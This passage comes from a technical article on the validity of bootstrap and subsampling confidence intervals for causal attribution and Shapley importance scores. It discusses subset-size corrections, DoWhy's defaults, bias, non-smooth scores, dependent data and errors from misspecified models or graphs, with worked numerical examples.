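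Morzywołek and colleagues then analysed 597 previously infected people from a COVID-19 vaccine trial. Of six characteristics, only country and the existing level of neutralising antibodies against the Omicron BA.1 strain had Shapley importance clearly above zero. The vaccine raised antibody levels more in people who started with low levels. The confidence intervals are for the overall size of the smoothed scores, which is hard to translate into a number a doctor could use.

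### Costs and limits

The theory replaces the assumption that a particular model is right with assumptions about how fast the learners improve, which an analyst can rarely check with a single data set. Those assumptions become demanding when there are many inputs. In one example from Morzywołek and colleagues, if the outcome and treatment functions are equally smooth, each needs more than about d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of inputs, so 20 inputs require more than about ten. The requirement is weaker if only a few inputs matter or the functions have some other simple structure the learner can use.

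Every new target also needs its own derivation. Moving from squared to absolute SHAP scores required a new smoothing function and stronger conditions, and Whitehouse and colleagues leave other summaries with kinks as an open problem. The method for change attribution covers the mean, the variance and the proportion of outcomes below a threshold, but its formula does not directly apply to the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in DoWhy's example. An analyst who refits can switch scores by changing a line of code, but has no proof that the new interval is valid.

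These standard errors mostly describe averages over a population. For many users this is the most important limit, because they often want to know about one case. An applicant whose wage or credit score changed gains little from learning how much education contributed on average. Methods for a single case exist, but they converge more slowly. Whitehouse and colleagues cite one by Miftachov and colleagues that estimates the SHAP score at a chosen point by smoothing over nearby data. With five continuous inputs and a regression function that has two derivatives, the best achievable error at a point generally shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/9), where n is the sample size. Halving that error would take about 23 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a population average.

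An analyst can avoid the slow rate by choosing a simpler target, such as the best linear approximation to wages. This approximation is also a property of the population, and its coefficients have ordinary standard errors. The variance formulas for linear mechanisms then give standard errors for one person's attributions under the approximation. The resulting intervals are valid for the linear approximation, which may differ from what people with that person's characteristics actually earn.

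## Whether the spread across refits matches the true sampling error

A percentile interval is valid only if the scores vary as much across refits as the estimate would across fresh data sets. Refitting on "random subsets", as Budhathoki and colleagues suggest, does not guarantee this, because the spread depends on the subsets' size and whether they are drawn with replacement.

Scores from large subsets vary less than the true sampling error because the subsets overlap. If two subsets each contain three quarters of the data, at least two thirds of the people in one are also in the other, so their scores are more alike than scores from two separate surveys. With small subsets, the spread is too large because a mechanism fitted to fewer people varies more. The two effects cancel when each subset contains half the data.

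### Subset size

We can derive the spread for a smooth score, meaning one that behaves like an average over the observations when the sample is large. Attributions from a linear regression are smooth in this sense. Suppose the score is the average of n independent observations with variance σ², so that its sampling variance is σ²/n. We draw a fraction f of the observations without replacement. Let A be the average of those drawn and B the average of those left out. The full-data average is fA + (1 − f)B, and the subset's score differs from it by

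A − [fA + (1 − f)B] = (1 − f)(A − B)

A and B come from different observations, so their variances add up to σ²/(fn) + σ²/((1 − f)n), which equals σ²/[f(1 − f)n]. Multiplying by (1 − f)² gives

variance across subsets = (1 − f)/f · σ²/n

For draws with replacement, the variance is (1/f) · σ²/n, because the draws are independent given the data. The table shows the effect on a nominal 95% percentile interval with many refits and normally distributed errors.

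| Fraction drawn | Repeats allowed | Spread, in standard errors | Coverage | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 95% | 1 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 1.15 | 98% | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | No | 0.33 | 49% | 3 |
| 0.75 | No | 0.58 | 74% | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | No | 1.00 | 95% | 1 |
| 0.25 | No | 1.73 | 99.9% | 0.58 |

In the linear example from the section on refitting, the mechanism's share was 5 with a standard error of 3.16, and the correct interval ran from −1.2 to 11.2. Refitting on subsets of 75% of the data, drawn without repeats, would give an interval from 1.4 to 8.6. Because this interval excludes zero, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the mechanism had changed.

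To repair the interval, the analyst multiplies each refit's distance from the full-data score by the correction factor and adds the result to that score. Rescaling just the two ends of the interval has the same effect, so the analyst doesn't need the individual scores. In the example, each end is 3.6 from the estimate, and multiplying that distance by 1.73 restores the interval of −1.2 to 11.2. Because every cause gets the same factor, the rescaled scores in each round still add up to a rescaled total. With two surveys, this works only if the analyst draws the same fraction from both.

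Statisticians have long used this correction in the delete-d jackknife, where each refit leaves out d observations and the variance is multiplied by (n − d)/d, which equals f/(1 − f). *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* (Shao and Wu, 1989) shows that leaving out one observation at a time fails for less smooth statistics such as the median. For these, d has to grow with the sample size, at a rate that depends on how smooth the statistic is. Refitting on 99% subsets is therefore a poor choice for a learner whose output can jump when the data change slightly, even with the correction.

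The spread across refits on half-samples needs no correction. *Confidence and Uncertainty Assessment for Distributional Random Forests* (2023) proves, for one type of random forest, that such refits reproduce the large-sample distribution of the estimate, including its variance. In the proof, each observation enters the subset independently with probability one half, so the subset's size varies slightly.

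### DoWhy's defaults

DoWhy's refitting function fit_and_compute, which had a different name in version 0.8, drew three quarters of the data by default in that version, according to its reference pages. The pages describe this as "a random subset" but don't specify whether it can contain repeats. Users can find out by setting the fraction to 1 and computing an interval for a coefficient in a linear mechanism. If the two ends of the interval are equal, every round used the same data, so the function draws without replacement.

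As noted earlier, the library's interval function adds a second error by returning a 90% interval when the stated level is 95%. An example in DoWhy's guide is consistent with this. It estimates π from 1,000 random points, repeats this 1,000 times and reports a 95% interval from 3.052 to 3.224. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.052, so the interval extends 1.66 standard errors to each side of its centre, which is close to the 1.64 expected for a 90% interval and below the 1.96 expected for a 95% interval.

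If the subsets contain no repeats, both errors make the interval too narrow. It extends 1.645 × 0.577 = 0.95 standard errors to each side, so with many refits it contains the true value about 66% of the time, although it is labelled a 95% interval. With the default of 20 refits, coverage falls to about 58%, because percentiles based on so few scores tend to lie too close to the centre. If the subsets can contain repeats, the two errors nearly cancel, and coverage is about 94% with many refits and 87% with 20.

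Users should change the level and the number of rounds as described earlier, and set the subset fraction to 0.5 when drawing without replacement or 1 when drawing with replacement. Someone who has only a printed interval from many 75% subsets drawn without replacement can roughly double the distance from the estimate to each end.

The estimate should come from a fit to all the data. By default, DoWhy reports the geometric median of the refits, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets of scores. Any bias that grows as the sample shrinks will be larger in this median than in the full-data estimate.

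Later versions of DoWhy solve one problem described in the section on causal graphs. Users no longer have to write their own function to repeat the library's choice of model in every round, because a March 2023 change gave fit_and_compute an option to do this. The change is recorded in *Граф коммитов* (2023), a mirror of DoWhy's development history.

### The number of refits

Each end of a percentile interval depends on the few scores in one tail. According to Hesterberg, Efron suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples, or even 25, are enough to estimate a standard error, but that a confidence interval needs 1,000. In one of Hesterberg's examples, the 95% interval for an average telephone repair time ran from 10.09 to 25.40 hours. With 10,000 resamples, the Monte Carlo standard errors of the two ends were 0.066 and 0.141 hours. The upper end is less certain because the distribution has a longer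 tail on that side. With 1,000 resamples, both errors would be about three times as large.

For normally distributed scores, each end of a 95% percentile interval has a Monte Carlo error of about 2.7/√B standard errors, where B is the number of refits. In the linear example, 1,000 refits would leave each end of the mechanism's interval uncertain by about 0.27 points. An interval of the form estimate ± 1.96 × standard deviation needs about a quarter as many refits for the same precision, because the standard deviation uses all the scores. However, this interval is always symmetric, even if the errors are asymmetric.

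Software defaults are lower than these recommendations. Stata's *bootstrap* command draws 50 full-size samples, which is reasonable for a standard error. EconML, a Python library for estimating treatment effects, draws 100. DoWhy draws 20, and Bloebaum's outlier example uses 10.

When one fit takes hours, 1,000 refits are impossible. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (Lam, 2022) shows how to get a valid interval from very few:

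θ̂ ± t_B · √[(1/B) Σ_b (θ*_b − θ̂)²]

Here θ̂ is the full-data score, θ*_b is the score from refit b, and t_B is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t-distribution with B degrees of freedom. In large samples, the error of θ̂ and the differences θ*_b − θ̂ behave like independent draws from the same normal distribution. The ratio of one such draw to the root mean square of B others follows a t-distribution, whose wider tails allow for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from so few refits.

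| Refits | t_B | Average distance from the estimate to each end, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.71 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.1 |

With unlimited refits the distance would be 1.96, so an analyst who runs 20 gets an interval only about 5% wider. In Lam's simulation estimating a quantile of an exponential distribution, a nominal 95% interval from a single resample had 92% coverage. The usual bootstrap methods cannot produce an interval from one resample.

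The three refits in the linear example gave shares of 7.0, 3.5 and −1.0 for the mechanism, compared with 5.0 for the full data. If the refits used full-size bootstrap samples, the formula would give an interval from −6.9 to 16.9. This is about twice as wide as the interval from many refits, but the extra width appropriately reflects the uncertainty from using only three.

*Cheap Subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals for fast and robust inference* extends the method to subsets drawn without replacement. The distances then need the correction for subset size before they go into the formula, and the validity proof requires a subset size that suits the sample. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) aims for more accurate coverage in finite samples by also estimating a standard error within each resample, from a similarly small number of inner resamples.

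### Bias and skewness

When the estimator is biased, the percentile interval shifts in the wrong direction even if its spread is right. This happened in the earlier example of a 90% interval for an estimator that was too high by a fifth of a standard error. A pivot interval, EconML's default, corrects the direction by reflecting the percentile interval around the estimate.

The bias-corrected interval achieves the same here by choosing different percentiles. optimagic's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, a page from the documentation of a Python library for fitting models, gives the formula. Let p be the share of refits that score no higher than the full-data estimate, and let z₀ = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To get the end that would normally be at the α quantile, one uses the quantile

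Φ(z_α + 2z₀)

where z_α is the normal quantile for α. In the example, the refits centre a fifth of a standard error above the estimate, so only 42% of them score lower and z₀ is −0.2. For the lower end, z_α + 2z₀ is −1.645 − 0.4 = −2.045, which corresponds to the 2nd percentile instead of the 5th. For the upper end it is 1.245, the 89th percentile instead of the 95th. These percentiles lie 1.84 standard errors below the estimate and 1.44 above it, as they should.

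With the same bias, only about 9 of 1,000 refits would fall below the lower end of a bias-corrected 95% interval, so the correction requires more refits than an ordinary percentile interval.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval also adjusts for skewness, which arises, for example, when the standard error grows with the true value. Software usually estimates this adjustment by refitting with each observation left out in turn, which can add 1,000 fits for a data set of 1,000 rows. Stata offers BCa intervals as an option.

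These corrections can remove only the bias that refitting reproduces. If the bias is proportional to 1/n, halving the sample doubles it. The added bias then equals the original bias, so a correction based on half-samples can remove all of it. If the bias of a flexible learner is proportional to n^(−1/3), halving the sample makes it only 26% larger, so the same correction would remove about a quarter of it. The corrected estimators of the previous section target this kind of bias directly.

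### Cheaper variance estimates for forests

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Refitting a 2,000-tree forest 1,000 times means growing two million trees, which is wasteful because the forest already contains 2,000 refits of a single tree.

*Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (2013) uses a forest's own trees to estimate the variance of its prediction. For each person in the training data, the method computes the covariance across trees between the prediction and the number of times that person appears in the tree's bootstrap sample. In a forest that predicts wages, if trees with more copies of one well-paid person tend to predict higher wages, that person has a large influence on the forest. The sum of the squared covariances over all people estimates the variance. With too few trees, the estimate is often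 far too high because chance covariances become positive when squared. A corrected version subtracts the expected excess.

*Generalized Random Forests* (2016) uses the bootstrap of little bags, which grows trees in small groups, or bags, that each draw their data from one half-sample. A forest of 2,000 trees might consist of 500 bags of four. The bag averages differ because the half-samples contain different people and because each average is based on only four randomly grown trees. The variance between trees within a bag measures the noise from tree growing. Suppose the bag averages have a variance of 13 and trees within a bag have a variance of 12. Averaging four trees leaves 12/4 = 3 of tree noise, so the sampling variance is 13 − 3 = 10. With few bags and noisy trees, this subtraction can give a negative variance, in which case the forest needs more trees.

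Little bags do not require a formula for how a forest adapts to its data. *Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effect Estimation for Longitudinal Data with High-Dimensional Confounding* (2025) uses them for this reason, since the weight the forest gives each observation depends on the random subsamples and on how the trees grow.

The method also suits unit-level attributions, because for a fixed unit every Shapley share is a weighted sum of predictions. For example, to get the coarse mechanism share, the analyst adds each forest's predictions for the old and new inputs, then takes half the difference between the new forest's sum and the old forest's. To estimate the variance of each forest's sum, the analyst adds the two predictions within each tree and applies the little-bags calculation to the results. If the surveys are separate, the variance of the mechanism's share is a quarter of the two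 forests' variances added together. Repeated half-sample forests are safer for scores that are not sums of predictions, such as arrow strengths, because the forest's score is then not the average of its trees' scores.

### Scores at or near zero

The arguments above assume a smooth score and fail for some common measures when the true value is zero. Suppose traffic has no direct effect on a website's delay. The strength of the arrow from traffic to delay in a linear mechanism is the squared coefficient times the variance of traffic. If that variance is 1 and the coefficient has a standard error of 0.07, the estimated strength averages 0.005, because squaring makes errors in either direction positive. Each full-size bootstrap refit adds a second error of the same size, so the refits average 0.01.

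If we ignore Monte Carlo error, every refit gives an arrow a strength above zero, even when its true strength is zero. In that case the percentile interval never contains the true value, however large the sample. A reader who checks whether the interval excludes zero will conclude that every arrow in the graph matters.

For a linear mechanism, the remedy is to compute an interval for the coefficient, which can be negative, and then convert it to an interval for the strength. A coefficient interval from −0.09 to 0.19 becomes a strength interval from 0 to 0.036.

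*Resampling Fewer Than n Observations* (Bickel, Götze and van Zwet, 1997) reviews failures of this kind. One is the absolute value of a mean, which has a kink at zero like the mean absolute SHAP score. If the true mean is zero, the error of the estimate is distributed like |Z|, where Z is a normal variable. The bootstrap instead produces |Z + Z′| − |Z′|, where Z′ is the error in the original data and Z is the error from resampling. Both errors shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, so the bootstrap distribution keeps the wrong shape.

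In discussing squared means, Bickel and colleagues warn against testing whether a score is zero with resampled data that do not satisfy that hypothesis. The analyst should first subtract the sample mean from every observation. They say the US Bureau of the Census appears to have made this mistake in a more complicated setting. To test whether a mechanism has changed at all, the analyst should likewise simulate data from a single mechanism fitted to both periods, because resampling each period separately would reproduce the apparent change in every resample.

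### Much smaller subsets

A more general remedy is to draw subsets containing only a small fraction of the data. An estimate from a subset of 100 people, drawn from a sample of 10,000, has about ten times the error of the original estimate. The original estimate is then close enough to use in place of the true value, and Z′ hardly matters.

Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, prove that subsampling gives valid confidence intervals in large samples under very weak conditions. Essentially, the estimate's error, multiplied by a suitable power of the sample size n, must converge to a fixed distribution as n grows. The subset size m must also grow, but slowly enough that m/n tends to zero. A constant fraction, such as DoWhy's 75%, does not meet this condition. After rescaling, it can give a valid interval for a smooth score,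 but at zero it fails in the same ways as the bootstrap.

The analyst also has to know how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows. If the error is proportional to 1/√n, the distances between the subset scores and the full-data score must be multiplied by √(m/n), where m is the subset size and n is the full sample size. For subsets of 1,000 from a sample of 10,000, that factor is 0.32. If the error is proportional to n^(−1/3), as it can be for a flexible learner, the factor is 0.46, and using 0.32 instead would make the interval about a third too narrow.

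Small subsets drawn with replacement can also contain repeats. Bickel and colleagues show that such subsets work in all the cases they examine, as long as the repeats have little effect on the score. Their extreme example is a statistic that equals 1 if any two observations are identical and 0 otherwise. For continuous data it should always be 0, but a sample drawn with replacement will often give 1. A nearest-neighbour learner has a similar weakness, because a person's nearest neighbour in a bootstrap sample may be a copy of that person.

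Where the ordinary bootstrap works, small subsets give a less accurate interval, although Bickel and colleagues show that combining results from different subset sizes can recover the lost accuracy. They leave the choice of the subset size, m, to other work. In practice, one can try several sizes and look for a range in which the rescaled interval barely changes. If the size is too small for the learner, the fitted models will be visibly different in kind, for instance trees with only two branches.

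Small subsets also help with extremes, where the ordinary bootstrap fails too. A full-size bootstrap sample contains the largest observation about 63% of the time, so most refits have the same largest value, whereas a fresh data set would have a different one. This matters for outlier scores when the event lies near the edge of the data, because the estimated probability then depends on a few of the largest residuals. Bickel and colleagues add that the bootstrap fails in essentially the same way for the ordinary average when the data have tails so heavy that the variance is infinite.

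### Unstable learners

Some learners change abruptly when the data change slightly. Suppose an analyst drops an input from the wage equation whenever its coefficient is not significant at the 5% level, and the true coefficient is twice its standard error. The analyst would drop the input in about 48% of all possible data sets. If the estimate in the actual data is 2.5 standard errors, bootstrap refits will drop the input about 29% of the time. If the estimate is 1 standard error, they will drop it about 83% of the time. In both cases the spread of the scores across refits is misleading, and no correction factor can fix it.

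A decision tree makes similar jumps when another variable becomes the best one to split on. Averaging many trees smooths out these jumps, which is why the methods for forests apply to the average, not to a single tree.

Learners that use random numbers during training cause a different problem. DoWhy's guide names three sources of error: the fitted model, the approximation of Shapley values and the samples drawn from the fitted model. Only the part of the first that comes from the data follows the formula for subset size. If V is the sampling variance and N is the variance from random training and simulation, the variance across refits without repeats is

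(1 − f)/f · V + N

With 75% subsets, the correction multiplies the whole variance by 3 and gives V + 3N. The score from a single trained model has variance V + N, so the corrected interval is too wide. Half-samples give V + N without any correction, which is another reason to prefer them. An analyst who must use a different fraction can estimate N by retraining several times on the same data, subtract it from the variance before rescaling, and add it back afterwards.

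### Dependent observations

All these methods treat the rows as independent draws, but rows of monitoring data are rarely independent. If a website records its delay every minute, one slow minute usually follows another. Suppose the correlation between successive minutes is 0.6 and falls off geometrically as the gap between minutes grows. The variance of the average delay is then (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4 times its value for independent data. Resampling individual minutes destroys this dependence and gives a standard error half the correct size. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true average about 67% of the time.

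Politis and Romano's method handles such series by using blocks of consecutive observations as the subsets, which preserves the dependence within each block. *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling* (Politis, Romano and Wolf, 2001) describes the same approach for series whose behaviour may change over time, for spatial data and for events that occur at irregular times.

A year of daily data contains 336 overlapping blocks of 30 days. The analyst refits the mechanisms on each block and multiplies each score's distance from the full-year score by √(30/365), or about 0.29. The blocks must be long enough to contain the dependence, but there must also be many of them. A year has only about 12 non-overlapping blocks of this length, so the 336 scores hold much less information than 336 independent scores would, which makes the ends of the interval more uncertain. Both requirements are harder to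 meet when comparing two months with 30 daily observations each, since blocks of 10 days would give only three non-overlapping blocks per month.

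## Errors that refitting cannot reveal

Even when the spread across refits equals the true sampling error, an interval can miss the true score, because every refit repeats the same assumptions. If a wage equation has the wrong shape or leaves out a cause, so do all 1,000 refits of it. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, split the expected squared error of an explanation into two parts:

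expected squared error = (average score over data sets − true score)² + variance over data sets

The expected squared error of a learned attribution is the learner's squared bias plus its variance, and refitting mainly estimates the variance. In their simulations, Golchian and Wright count an interval as successful if it contains the learner's average explanation. Intervals could meet this criterion every time even if they never contained the score under the true function.

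### A straight line through a curve

Suppose two firms use the same pay scale, under which a worker with x years of experience earns 12 + 1.8x − 0.03x² dollars an hour on average. Experience is spread evenly from 0 to 20 years at the first firm and from 10 to 30 years at the second. A worker has 10 years of experience while at the first firm and 12 after moving to the second. The worker's expected wage rises from $27.00 to $29.28, and the whole $2.28 increase is due to experience.

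An analyst who doesn't know the scale fits a straight line to each payroll. With unlimited data, the lines would be 14 + 1.2x and 23 + 0.6x. The second line is flatter because raises get smaller with experience and the second firm's staff are more senior. The linear split attributes $1.80 to experience and $2.40 to a change in mechanism that never happened. The table shows typical 95% intervals if individual wages vary around the scale with a standard deviation of $5.

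| People per firm | Experience (true share 2.28) | Mechanism (true share 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.45 to 2.15 | −0.6 to 5.4 |
| 500 | 1.69 to 1.91 | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.77 to 1.83 | 2.1 to 2.7 |

With 50 people per firm, the mechanism's interval contains zero in about 65% of data sets. With 500 it almost never does.

Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) explain in *Assumption Lean Regression* that, in large samples, resampling whole rows gives valid intervals for the best-fitting straight line, whatever the shape of the true relation. But that line depends on where the inputs fall. In one of their examples, the same curve relates income to education for men and women, but the two groups differ in how educated they are. Straight lines fitted to each group therefore have different slopes, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the relation between education and income is different for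 women.

*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence, which suggests checking whether the fit changes when the distribution of the inputs changes. If the analyst keeps only workers with 10 to 20 years of experience, both firms have the same best line, with a slope of 0.9, and the false mechanism share disappears. The share for experience stays at $1.80, so the check reveals the problem but does not fully correct it.

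A scatter plot would probably not reveal the curve, since the gap between curve and line has a standard deviation of only 90 cents. A test of an added squared term is more sensitive. At the 5% level, it would detect the curve in a single firm about 98% of the time with 500 people, but only about a quarter of the time with 50.

Observational attributions need a second model to describe how the inputs depend on each other. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) shows that if the chosen class of models excludes the true dependence, the scores converge to the wrong value. The paper bounds this bias by a multiple of √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true dependence and the closest one in the class. It says flexible models make the bias negligible next to sampling error because their KL tends to zero. But sampling error shrinks in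 proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so the bound guarantees this only if KL shrinks faster than 1/n.

### Shrinkage from regularisation

Regularisation adds a penalty for large coefficients, which accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With a single input and a true coefficient β, the average estimate is

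s / (s + λ) · β

where s is the sum of the squared input values. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) uses this formula to show how the bootstrap fails.

Suppose the true coefficient is 3 in both periods, the input has mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is 250. In an old survey of 1,000 people, s is about 1,000 and the estimate averages 2.4. In a new survey of 250 people, the estimate averages 1.5. For a person whose input is 1 in both years, the mechanism's attribution averages −0.9 although nothing changed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the 95% interval for that attribution runs from about −1.3 to −0.5.

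Refitting can also add bias. Half-samples of the old survey have an s of about 500, so their estimates average 2.0, further from 3 than the original 2.4. Full-size bootstrap samples have the same s on average, but a fall in s lowers the estimate more than an equal rise raises it, so the average estimate still falls. The drop is tiny with 1,000 people, but with 20 people and λ = 5, the average shrinkage factor falls from 0.80 to about 0.79.

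Percentile intervals therefore work poorly for penalised regressions. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) rejects them for the lasso because they are too narrow. According to *Regularized Ordinal Regression and the ordinalNet R Package* (2017), Goeman and colleagues deliberately left standard errors out of their penalised regression software because the coefficients are too biased for standard errors to yield sound intervals. *Ridge, lasso, and elastic-net estimations of the modified Poisson and least-squares regressions* (2024) recommends percentile intervals from refits that include the choice of penalty strength. Such refits capture the uncertainty in that choice but don't remove the shrinkage.

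The pivot interval does better. It reflects the refits around the estimate, which moves the centre from 2.0 to 2.8 in the half-sample example. In the simulations of *Asymptotic Properties of Lasso+mLS and Lasso+Ridge in Sparse High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2013), pivot intervals had much more accurate coverage than percentile intervals. Using the lasso only to select inputs and then fitting those inputs by least squares improved the results further. DoWhy uses plain percentile intervals, labelled in its code as "without bias correction".

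Halving the penalty and recomputing the scores is a simple way to expose shrinkage. In the two-survey example, this changes the mechanism's false share from −0.9 to −0.67, which indicates that the penalty produces at least part of that share.

### Missing causes and missing values

Suppose hourly pay rises by $2 for each year of education and by $2 for each point of skill, and the survey doesn't record skill. People with an extra year of education have 0.5 more points of skill on average in the old survey and 1 more point in the new one. A regression on education alone estimates the effect of a year of education at $2 + $2 × 0.5 = $3 in the old survey and $2 + $2 × 1 = $4 in the new one.

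Suppose a person with average education studies for two more years, while their skill and the population averages stay the same. The pay rule raises their wage by $4, all due to education. The regressions attribute $7 to education and $1 to the mechanism. A larger survey would only estimate the coefficients of 3 and 4 more precisely.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem in data on 10,459 credit applicants. The researchers measured an input's importance by how much the prediction error rises when that input's values are shuffled. When the only input was the share of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance, the interval for its importance excluded zero, but the interval included zero after the researchers added other inputs.

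Adding inputs works only if someone has recorded them. For unrecorded inputs, Donnelly and colleagues ask how strong a missing variable would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Their method, UNIVERSE, finds every model in a class whose error is below a chosen limit. It then reports the range of importance across those models, widened to account for sampling error. The limit represents how much the true relation could differ between groups with different values of the missing variable.

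The researchers applied this method to an external risk score that banks often buy. The best small decision tree misclassified 29% of applicants. Raising the error limit to 32% admitted models that did not rely on the risk score at all, so a moderately strong missing variable could replace it. In simulations on four data sets, the ranges met their 80% coverage target, but the researchers supplied the correct error limit and the correct allowance for shifts in the data, which an analyst would have to guess.

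Missing values cause a different error when an analyst fills the gaps only once before refitting, because every refit treats the same guesses as data. Golchian and Wright removed 10% to 40% of the values in simulated data sets of 1,000 rows and found that filling the gaps once underestimates the variance. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with different plausible values, refits on each version and pools the results. In most cases, it was the only method that came close to the intended coverage.

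After 40% of the values were removed from data on 1,599 red wines, filling the gaps with averages made alcohol look far less important for quality than it did in the complete data. The mean squared prediction error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, so a check of accuracy alone could easily miss the problem.

### A wrong causal graph

DoWhy's guide says that confidence intervals help quantify the uncertainty from "modeling inaccuracies", but it lists only random variation between fits or samples as sources of error. Every refit uses the same causal graph, which the user supplies, so refitting cannot reveal errors in the graph.

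In the website example, traffic affects database load, and both affect delay. For the slow afternoon with a delay of 23, the correct graph attributes 10 units to traffic, 12 to the database and 1 to the remaining noise. Suppose the engineer draws the first arrow backwards, from load to traffic. The regression of traffic on load has a slope of 0.4, so a load of 6 predicts a traffic of 2.4, and the observed traffic of 1 leaves a residual of −1.4. Substituting into the delay equation gives 4.6 × 6 = 27.6 units for the database, 4 × −1.4 = −5.6 for traffic and 1 for the remaining noise, which again add up to 23.

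With 1,000 rows, the 95% interval for the database would run from 11.7 to 12.3 under the correct graph and from 27.3 to 27.9 under the wrong one. If the noise is normally distributed, both graphs fit the data equally well, however many rows there are.

Blöbaum and colleagues provide one function that tests a graph against data and another that evaluates the fitted mechanisms. The first can reject a graph that implies an independence the data contradict. But both graphs here connect every pair of variables, so neither implies an independence that the function could test. If the noise were uniformly distributed instead of normal, the residuals from the backward arrow would depend on load, and a test on enough data could detect that dependence. Otherwise the engineer needs outside knowledge or an experiment, such as adding artificial load to see whether traffic responds. If several graphs remain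 plausible, the engineer can compute the scores under each and report them side by side.

### Inputs outside the training range

The unit-level method applies each mechanism to inputs from the other period, which may lie outside the data used to fit it. Suppose another worker has 5 years of experience at the first firm and 25 years at the second firm two decades later. The shared pay scale raises the expected wage by $18, from $20.25 to $38.25. This time the analyst uses decision trees, which match the scale exactly within the range of experience in each firm's data and predict a constant wage beyond either end of it.

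| | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| True scale, both firms | 20.25 | 38.25 |
| Trees from the first firm | 20.25 | 36.00 |
| Trees from the second firm | 27.00 | 38.25 |

The trees attribute $13.50 to experience and $4.50 to the mechanism. These sum to the correct $18, so a completeness check does not reveal the error in the split. Refitting does not reveal it either, because the refitted trees are flat in the same places.

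The same problem affects permutation importance, the shuffling measure that Donnelly and colleagues used. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that when inputs are correlated, shuffling one of them makes the model predict on combinations absent from its training data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) relates the shuffled score to the total index, the variance that remains once all the other inputs are known. The two match when the inputs are independent, but not when they are correlated. The unit-level method has the same problem because it mixes old and new inputs.

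Before trusting a score, the analyst can count how many people in the training data resemble each counterfactual point. Here, the second firm has nobody with 5 years of experience, and the first has nobody with 25. The analyst can also try a learner that extrapolates differently. For this worker, the straight lines from the earlier example attribute $0 to the mechanism, while the trees attribute $4.50. The lines happen to be right, but even an analyst who didn't know that could tell from the disagreement that the answer depends on extrapolation.

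### Reselecting the model and comparing good models

Choosing the model again in every refit makes some of these errors visible. Suppose the analyst with 50 people per firm tests for a squared term each time and keeps it if it is significant. Some refits will use a curve and others a line, so the mechanism's scores will vary between the two answers. If the analyst considers only straight lines, refitting cannot reveal the answer a curve would give.

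Berk and colleagues warn that trying transformations and extra inputs until a model fits well can invalidate later inference. If the search is automatic, repeating it in each refit addresses at least part of this problem. But an analyst who chose the model by looking at plots can't easily repeat that step for 1,000 refits.

Reselection also keeps only the best model from each round, so a model that always comes a close second never appears in the results. The set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best is called the Rashomon set. *UNIVERSE* uses such sets, and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking of inputs from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-best trees. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.71 for a diabetes data set and −0.22 for a bank data set. When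 the best 100 trees replaced the single best tree, tau rose to 0.89 and 0.64.

The set of near-best models depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a data set of 124 rows. The number of near-best trees per sample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one input ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across these trees, so some of them did not rely on it. In another sample, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every near-best tree relied on it.

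Their method therefore combines both sources of variation. It finds the near-best models in every bootstrap sample, computes the importance of each input in each model, and averages the resulting distributions over the samples. In four simulations, ranges computed this way from one data set contained 95% of the true importance values computed on 500 new data sets. Ranges from bootstrapping a single learner missed almost all of those values for at least one input. These were box-plot ranges, which would contain about 99% of a normal distribution, so the 95% result does not show that a 95% interval would have correct coverage.

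The main obstacle is that researchers can list all near-best models only for a few classes, such as small decision trees and linear models. The analyst must also decide how much worse than the best a model may be. For misclassification rates, a formula in the UNIVERSE paper gives the extra error to allow for sampling:

√[ln(C/δ) / (2n)]

Here C is an upper bound on the number of good models, δ is the accepted chance of leaving one out, and n is the sample size. With C = 10,000, δ = 10% and n = 1,000 people, the allowance is about 7.6 percentage points. An allowance this large could admit many models noticeably worse than the best.

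### The reliability simulation

Budhathoki and colleagues tested how accurate their scores are when the mechanisms are learned. They generated 100 pairs of true models with one to five inputs, some linear and some polynomials of degree two to four with interactions, and drew the coefficients uniformly between −5 and 5. For each period they drew 2,000 rows of standard normal inputs and applied the true models to get the outputs. They then fitted linear regression and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, and compared the estimated attributions with those from the true models.

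The errors were small when the true mechanisms were linear, whichever learner they used, and larger and more variable when the mechanisms were polynomial. They conclude that both of their methods are accurate for linear mechanisms.

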